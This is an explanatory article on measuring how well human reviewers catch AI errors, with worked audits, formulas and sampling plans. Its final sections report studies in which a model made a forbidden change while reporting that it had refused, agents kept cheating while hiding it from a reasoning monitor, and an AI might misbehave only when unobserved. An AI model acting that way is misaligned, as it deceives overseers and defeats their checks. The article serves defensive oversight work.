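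Even when checking is worthwhile, it may be hard to get people to do it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational company may therefore delay adopting a better AI, rely on AI alone, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

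The same figures illustrate a simplified version of the argument. Suppose the company pays a bonus for each correct decision and cannot reduce the reviewer's basic pay to compensate. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who checks nothing earns the bonus 95% of the time, and one who checks everything earns it 98% of the time. The bonus must be at least $333 for that three-percentage-point increase to be worth $10 of effort. At a 1% error rate, it must be at least $1,667, and the company pays it almost every time whether or not anyone checked. Paying for each planted error that a reviewer catches should cost less, because a reviewer who checks nothing earns no bonus. The company would also have to penalize mistaken overrides, or reviewers could collect the money by rejecting everything.

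Checking costs less if people know where the AI is likely to fail, and Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the overall error rate is 1%, but 80% of the errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the cases. The error rate in that tenth is 8%, so checking one of those decisions saves $48. Reviewers who check only those cases catch 48% of all errors with a tenth of the work, so a company in this position can't justify catching none.

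The manager's reply holds only if the AI's error rate has fallen, and establishing that requires an independent measurement. The $1,000 must also include harm to people outside the company. A lender loses little when it wrongly refuses an applicant, but the applicant may lose a home. A reviewer who saves effort in a way that harms the applicant is rational only in a narrow sense.

A growing number of decisions can also undermine the reply. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of failures rises if the number of decisions grows faster than the error rate falls. In the earlier example of reviewers who adjust perfectly to a better AI, missed errors fall from 2% to 0.7% of decisions. If the company then makes three times as many decisions, it misses slightly more errors than before. Growth on that scale is plausible in fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit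 work and AI makes submissions easy to write.

Reviewers may also check less because they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion they search less and reject a smaller share of applications, though nothing suggests that the applications have improved. The patents they grant are also less likely to be valid.

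Finally, the calculation treats the error rate as stable. An organization that sensibly stops checking a reliable AI can no longer notice when the AI fails, and the heart-sound study suggests that even people who are still checking may miss failures. The organization should keep some checking that does not depend on the current error rate, such as blind re-review of a small random sample.

### How far the catch rate should fall

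Signal detection theory can also show how far C should fall when the AI improves by less than in that example, where its error rate went from 5% to 1%. If reviewers stay equally skilled and the error rate changes from E₁ to E₂, their threshold for overriding should rise by

Shift = ln[(1 − E₂) ÷ E₂ × E₁ ÷ (1 − E₁)] ÷ d′

The new catch rate is the one whose z-value is z(C) minus the shift, and the same rule gives the new M. For the same reviewers, whose d′ is 2.0, the results are as follows:

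| AI error rate | Catch rate | Mistaken-override rate | Override rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 55% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 2.5% | 46% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

When the error rate halves, C can fall by about 14 points without any negligence. Overrides fall by more than half, so an override rate that drops faster than the error rate is not by itself a sign of trouble. The calculation assumes that the original threshold suited the harms involved and that those harms haven't changed.

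C should fall less for more skilled reviewers. If a team starts with a C of 90% and the same M, its C would drop only to about 85% when the error rate halves. In Dell'Acqua's model, where people can see from the AI's scores which cases are doubtful, C falls by 3 to 9 points each time the error rate halves. An organization should therefore calculate the expected fall from its own C, M and E.

If the error rate has not changed, the formula does not predict a fall in C, so the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers needs another explanation. M helps narrow down the cause, because a higher threshold lowers both M and C. If only C falls, reviewers may be reading less carefully, or the AI may have stopped making obvious mistakes while still making subtle ones. To tell these apart, the organization can give reviewers some of the AI's old errors again, unmarked, and see whether they still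 catch them.

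## Reading the two rates together over time

An organization that repeats its re-review every quarter can see whether E, C and M move together or apart. The comparison is fair only if the organization measures them the same way each time, so it needs to take most of the precautions before anyone sees a result.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Calculate both rates from the same decisions, meaning those that a person reviewed in the same period, counted in the same unit.
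2. Before looking at any results, fix the definition of an error, the sampling plan, the method for calculating intervals and the thresholds that will trigger action.
3. Record the date of every change to the AI, its instructions, the review software and the standard that re-reviewers apply.
4. Sort cases into a few types, so that a change in the mix of cases can't pass for a change in the AI or the reviewers.
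5. Report E, C, M and missed errors with intervals, as well as the gap.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that analysts who choose their methods after seeing the data can keep changing the statistic or the threshold until the results look stable. To guard against this, a company might decide in advance to investigate if C falls by more than ten points, and to restore full review if the upper end of the interval for missed errors exceeds 3%.

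A small change in a standard can hide a real trend. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) cite an audit of AI tools that write medical notes, in which new instructions for the AI grader raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. They also count a grader as new when its supplier updates the underlying model, even if the product keeps its name. It makes sense to treat the AI whose decisions people review the same way. If it is updated mid-quarter, the analyst should calculate separate rates for the decisions before and after the update.

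Giving re-reviewers old cases without marking them as old can reveal whether they have become stricter. Re-reviewers also need new cases, because the old ones can't show how well anyone judges the kinds of case that have arrived since. When the old cases no longer resemble current work, Jarmak recommends openly ending the series and starting a new one.

A quarterly report can also reveal a problem three months too late. Medical statisticians developed a faster method for monitoring surgeons, the risk-adjusted CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, and Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using it to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI grader. It would also work for missed errors. To watch for a doubling in the odds of a missed error, the analyst keeps a running total, adding ln(2 ÷ (1 + p)) when a re-reviewer finds an error in an approved decision and subtracting ln(1 + p) when the decision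 was sound, where p is the usual chance of an error in that type of case. The total never drops below zero. If p is 2%, each error adds 0.67 and each sound approval subtracts 0.02. In a difficult type of case with a p of 20%, an error adds only 0.51. The organization investigates as soon as the total passes a limit it chose beforehand.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company's reviewers handle 50,000 AI decisions a quarter. The company re-reviews 500 overrides and 2,000 approvals, chosen at random, and does the same a year later.

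| | First quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Re-reviewed overrides where the AI was wrong | 350 of 500 (70%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Re-reviewed approvals where the AI was wrong | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 36 of 2,000 (1.8%) |
| Estimated errors caught | 1,750 | 800 |
| Estimated errors missed | 950 | 882 |

For the first quarter, the rates are

E = (1,750 + 950) ÷ 50,000 = 5.4%

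C = 1,750 ÷ 2,700 = 65%

M = (2,500 − 1,750) ÷ (50,000 − 2,700) = 1.6%

Missed errors = 950 ÷ 50,000 = 1.9%

The next table gives the results for both quarters, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets.

| | First quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| AI error rate (E) | 5.4% (4.9 to 6.1) | 3.4% (2.9 to 4.0) |
| Catch rate (C) | 65% (58 to 72) | 48% (40 to 56) |
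| Mistaken-override rate (M) | 1.6% (1.4 to 1.8) | 0.4% (0.4 to 0.5) |
| Missed errors | 1.9% (1.4 to 2.5) | 1.8% (1.3 to 2.4) |
| Gap (points) | 0.4 (−0.1 to 1.1) | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.0) |

C is what document-search researchers call *recall*, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared ways to calculate a confidence interval for recall when it is estimated from separate samples of two groups, as C is here. The usual normal approximation often gave intervals that were too narrow. Webber's preferred method simulates thousands of pairs of error counts that could plausibly have produced the two samples, calculates recall from each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The intervals in the table come from an approximation of that method.

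With samples this large, the two methods nearly agree, but small samples can be badly misleading. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25%, but samples of 100 from each group give an average estimate of 31%. About one time in 20, the sample of documents the search left out would contain no relevant documents, and recall would appear to be 100%. Similarly, a company that re-reviews only 100 approvals can find no errors among them and calculate a perfect catch rate.

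### What changed in the audit

The AI's error rate fell by about two points (interval 1.2 to 2.9), but C, the share of its errors that reviewers caught, also fell, by 17 points (6 to 28). The two changes roughly offset each other, so about as many errors got through as before. If C had stayed at 65%, reviewers would have missed about 590 errors in the later quarter instead of 882. The figures for missed errors are less precise than they look, because they are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 0.7.

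The gap between the two rates is a poor measure of these changes. It widened by one percentage point even though missed errors fell slightly, because mistaken overrides fell from 1.5% of decisions to 0.4%.

The signal detection formula given earlier predicts that these reviewers would catch about 57% of errors in the later quarter if they adjusted perfectly to the better AI. A model by Lijo predicts an even larger fall. It assumes that people keep checking a piece of work for as long as the time is well spent. The rate of missed errors therefore stays the same as the AI improves, until the AI is so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile at all. If that rate is 1.9% for this team, C should fall to about 44%. The measured 48% lies between the two predictions, so the fall is not by itself evidence of negligence. Neither prediction shows that 1.9% was an acceptable rate of missed errors to begin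 with.

The fall in M to 0.4% helps to show what the reviewers were doing differently. If they had just left a quarter of the files unopened, C would have dropped to about 49%, close to what the company measured, but M would have dropped only to 1.2%. Their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, at 2.5 in the first quarter and 2.6 a year later. They were about as good as before at telling errors from sound work, but needed to be more certain before they objected. The company should find out why before it pays for training.

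Mistakes by the re-reviewers could account for part of the fall. If they wrongly fault 1% of sound decisions, the corrected catch rate falls from 78% to 67%, a smaller drop from a higher level.

### Adjusting for the mix of cases

Easier cases could also explain some of the AI's improvement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 attempts by coding agents to make open-source software run faster. Maintainers accepted almost none of these between January and April 2025, but 53% to 69% a month from May onwards. Nearly all the early attempts came from a single agent, Devin, so the rise doesn't show that maintainers became more lenient. Acceptance also varied with project size, from 64% in small projects to 44% in large ones.

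When the mix of cases changes over time, for example between simple and complex ones, the usual remedy is to calculate what the later error rate would have been with the earlier mix.

| | Simple cases | Error rate | Complex cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 30,000 | 3.0% | 20,000 | 9.0% |
| A year later | 40,000 | 2.3% | 10,000 | 7.6% |

Simple cases made up 60% of the first quarter's work, so the adjusted rate for the later quarter is 0.6 × 2.3% + 0.4 × 7.6%, or 4.4%. On comparable work, the AI's error rate fell by one percentage point, from 5.4% to 4.4%. The rest of the apparent two-point improvement came from the later quarter's easier mix of cases.

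To adjust C, the analyst should weight each type by its share of the first quarter's errors, because C is a share of errors, not decisions. The adjustment also needs enough errors of each type. The company found only 36 to 40 errors among the approvals, so it could separate two types, or perhaps three, before the estimates became too imprecise to use.

Reweighting by type deals mainly with *covariate shift*, in which different cases arrive. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes this from *label shift*, in which some answers become correct more or less often, and *concept drift*, in which the right answer for the same case changes. If a new law makes last year's correct answer wrong, for example, the cases look the same as before, so reweighting doesn't correct for the change. The paper also criticizes the common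 practice of having clinicians periodically check average performance by hand, since a decline may have done harm before they notice it.

### Patterns and rival explanations

| E | C | M | Missed errors | Likely reading | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Fall | The AI improved and reviewers kept up | Easier cases, or more lenient re-reviewers | Apply the earlier mix of cases; re-grade unmarked old cases |
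| Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady or fall | The AI improved and reviewers object less readily | The remaining errors are harder to spot | Give reviewers old errors again, unmarked |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | Rise | Reviewers check less or object less readily | The AI has adapted to reviewers' tastes | Mix errors by the old and new versions on the same cases |
| Steady | Falls | Steady | Rise | Reviewers have become worse at recognizing errors | The AI makes new kinds of error | Compare C on old and new kinds of error |
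| Steady | Steady | Falls | Steady | Reviewers have stopped rejecting good work | Fewer cases that turn on taste | Read the recorded reasons for overrides |
| Rises | Steady or falls | Steady | Rise | The AI got worse | Harder cases, or stricter re-reviewers | Apply the earlier mix of cases; re-grade unmarked old cases |

Stricter re-reviewers are easy to mistake for a real decline, because they raise measured E and lower measured C at the same time.

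An AI that has adapted to its reviewers' tastes is harder to detect. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of answers that evaluators rated perfect rose by 48%, to more than 80%, after the model was trained on human feedback, but the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were literally true but misleading. Reviewers of such an AI might approve more of its good work and more of its errors. To test for this, the company can take cases that both the old and new versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, and show reviewers the wrong answers from both. If reviewers still catch the old version's errors but miss the new one's, the errors have become more convincing. If they miss more of both than they used to, the reviewers have changed.

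An analyst can test some explanations for a falling override rate without measuring E, the AI's error rate. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents over seven months. On average, each reviewer's approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half, while written comments became scarcer. The typical size of a code change stayed the same, so the work had probably not become simpler. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The rise also followed each person's experience more closely than the calendar, which is some evidence against the agents having improved.

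Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, but acknowledge that without a measure of code quality they cannot rule out that the agents improved. Their comparison with human-written code is consistent with either explanation. Each reviewer also gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and time are hard to separate. Blind re-review of a few hundred approved changes from the start and end of the period would have been more informative than all of these comparisons.

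### What to do about each pattern

An organization can **reduce review** when E and missed errors have both fallen, even after adjusting for case mix, and the upper end of the interval for E is low enough to tolerate. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual way to do this. The AI, or a second model, gives each decision a confidence score between 0 and 1. A person reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and a small random sample of the others. An error in this sample raises the threshold sharply, while an error among the low-scoring decisions lowers it slightly.

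Suppose the company will accept 10% of errors going unreviewed, spot-checks 5% of high-scoring decisions, and sets the method's step size at 0.01. An error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, and any other error lowers it by 0.001. In the long run, the expected share of errors that nobody reviews will differ from 10% by at most

(1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ spot-check rate) ÷ number of errors

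That is about 7 points with 1,682 errors, but 100 points with 120 errors, which guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues propose a different measure for systems that seldom err. The method also assumes that people correct every error they review. Reviewers who catch only 48% of errors would miss about half of those the method sent them.

Stopping review altogether takes stronger evidence. In an example by Lijo, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below about 0.85%, and establishing that with 95% confidence would require auditing 352 drafts and finding no errors.

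The company should **restore review** when missed errors have risen because reviewers check less. It should then measure C again to confirm that the remedy worked, since reviewers may do more without catching more errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents, ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on tasks where they found many. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned review screen that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

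Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and re-checking long runs of approvals. Rotation is sensible, but a long run is weak evidence of a problem, because a reviewer who rightly rejects 2% of decisions will still approve any given 100 in a row about 13% of the time.

**Retraining reviewers** is appropriate when C has fallen, M hasn't, and reviewers are missing new kinds of error. The training should use recent errors and show which test or document would have exposed each one. If reviewers are missing kinds of error they used to catch, the cause is more likely fatigue or time pressure.

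Organizations should **hold back autonomy**, meaning permission for the AI to act without approval, when E has risen, when the AI may have adapted to reviewers' tastes, or when nobody can yet explain the change. Jarmak advises against adjusting the approval threshold in the meantime, because that doesn't restore the evidence that approval indicates quality. Current guidance from the FDIC and the other US bank regulators likewise suggests that banks adjust or redevelop a conventional model that persistently falls outside their own performance thresholds. The restriction can be partial, as in Gaube and colleagues' example of a hospital committee that limits a diagnostic AI to certain groups of patients.

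The company in the worked audit said it would investigate if C fell by more than ten points, and C fell by 17. Missed errors stayed below the level at which the company would restore full review. The company should therefore find out why reviewers hesitate to object, and should not treat the 2% override rate as a reason to remove them. Without reviewers, all 1,682 errors would get through instead of 882.

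### When a few errors do most of the harm

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but a missed-error rate counts every error equally. Suppose 879 of the 882 missed errors cost $100 each and the other three cost $500,000 each. Those three account for about 94% of the loss, but a random sample of 2,000 of the 49,000 approvals has an 88% chance of including none of them.

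Weighting errors by severity means the report reflects their importance better, but it doesn't make the sample more informative. The three severe errors caused a true loss of $1.5 million. Because each sampled approval represents 24.5 decisions, the estimated loss would be zero if the sample contained none of them and about $12 million if it contained one.

Sampling high-stakes decisions more heavily works better. Suppose the company can identify 1,000 approvals that involved large sums or could not be undone. It could re-review all of them, plus 1,000 of the other 48,000, for the same effort as before. If the three severe errors are in the high-stakes group, re-reviewers will read all three, but the margin of error for ordinary decisions grows by about 40%. This plan still misses most severe errors in decisions that looked routine, such as a one-line configuration change that takes down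 a payment system. It also relies on re-reviewers to recognize a severe error when they read one.

### AI that misbehaves seldom or only when unobserved

Khurdi (*No Task Fails Every Time*, 2026) ran nine AI models repeatedly on 20 business tasks, each of which gave the model a chance to do irreversible damage, such as making a change without the required approval. Software compared the database before and after each run to see what the model had done. No model did damage on every run of any task. In the initial set of models, when a model was capable of damage on a task, a single run missed it 80% of the time. The most capable model did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A tester would need to run that task 18 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage.

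These tasks were designed to elicit misbehavior, and real work may offer fewer opportunities for it. But rarer misbehavior is harder to find by sampling. If an AI misbehaves once in 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 2,000 will contain no example about 82% of the time.

Re-reviewers also need to check what the AI did rather than rely on its report. One family of models in Khurdi's study made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. Graders who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

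Deliberate misbehavior is even harder to measure. If the company draws its sample after decisions take effect, the AI can't know which ones re-reviewers will read, so it can't behave well only in those. But it could misbehave in actions that run without human review, which neither E nor the override rate covers. It could also misbehave only on the few occasions when it had the most to gain. If it did so in five of the 49,000 approvals, the sample would have only about a 19% chance of including any of them. Repeated tests in an isolated copy of the system can reveal rare behavior, but an AI that recognizes a test may behave better during it than at work.

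An organization is more likely to catch harmful actions if it samples unreviewed actions separately, checks every irreversible one, and compares records from before and after. Reading the AI's written reasoning may also help. Jarmak describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitoring model that read a coding agent's reasoning detected cheating much better than one that saw only its actions. But after heavy training against the monitor, the agents kept cheating while their reasoning looked innocent. Even with these measures, an organization can miss an act that leaves no trace in its records, or one whose harm its re-reviewers do not understand.
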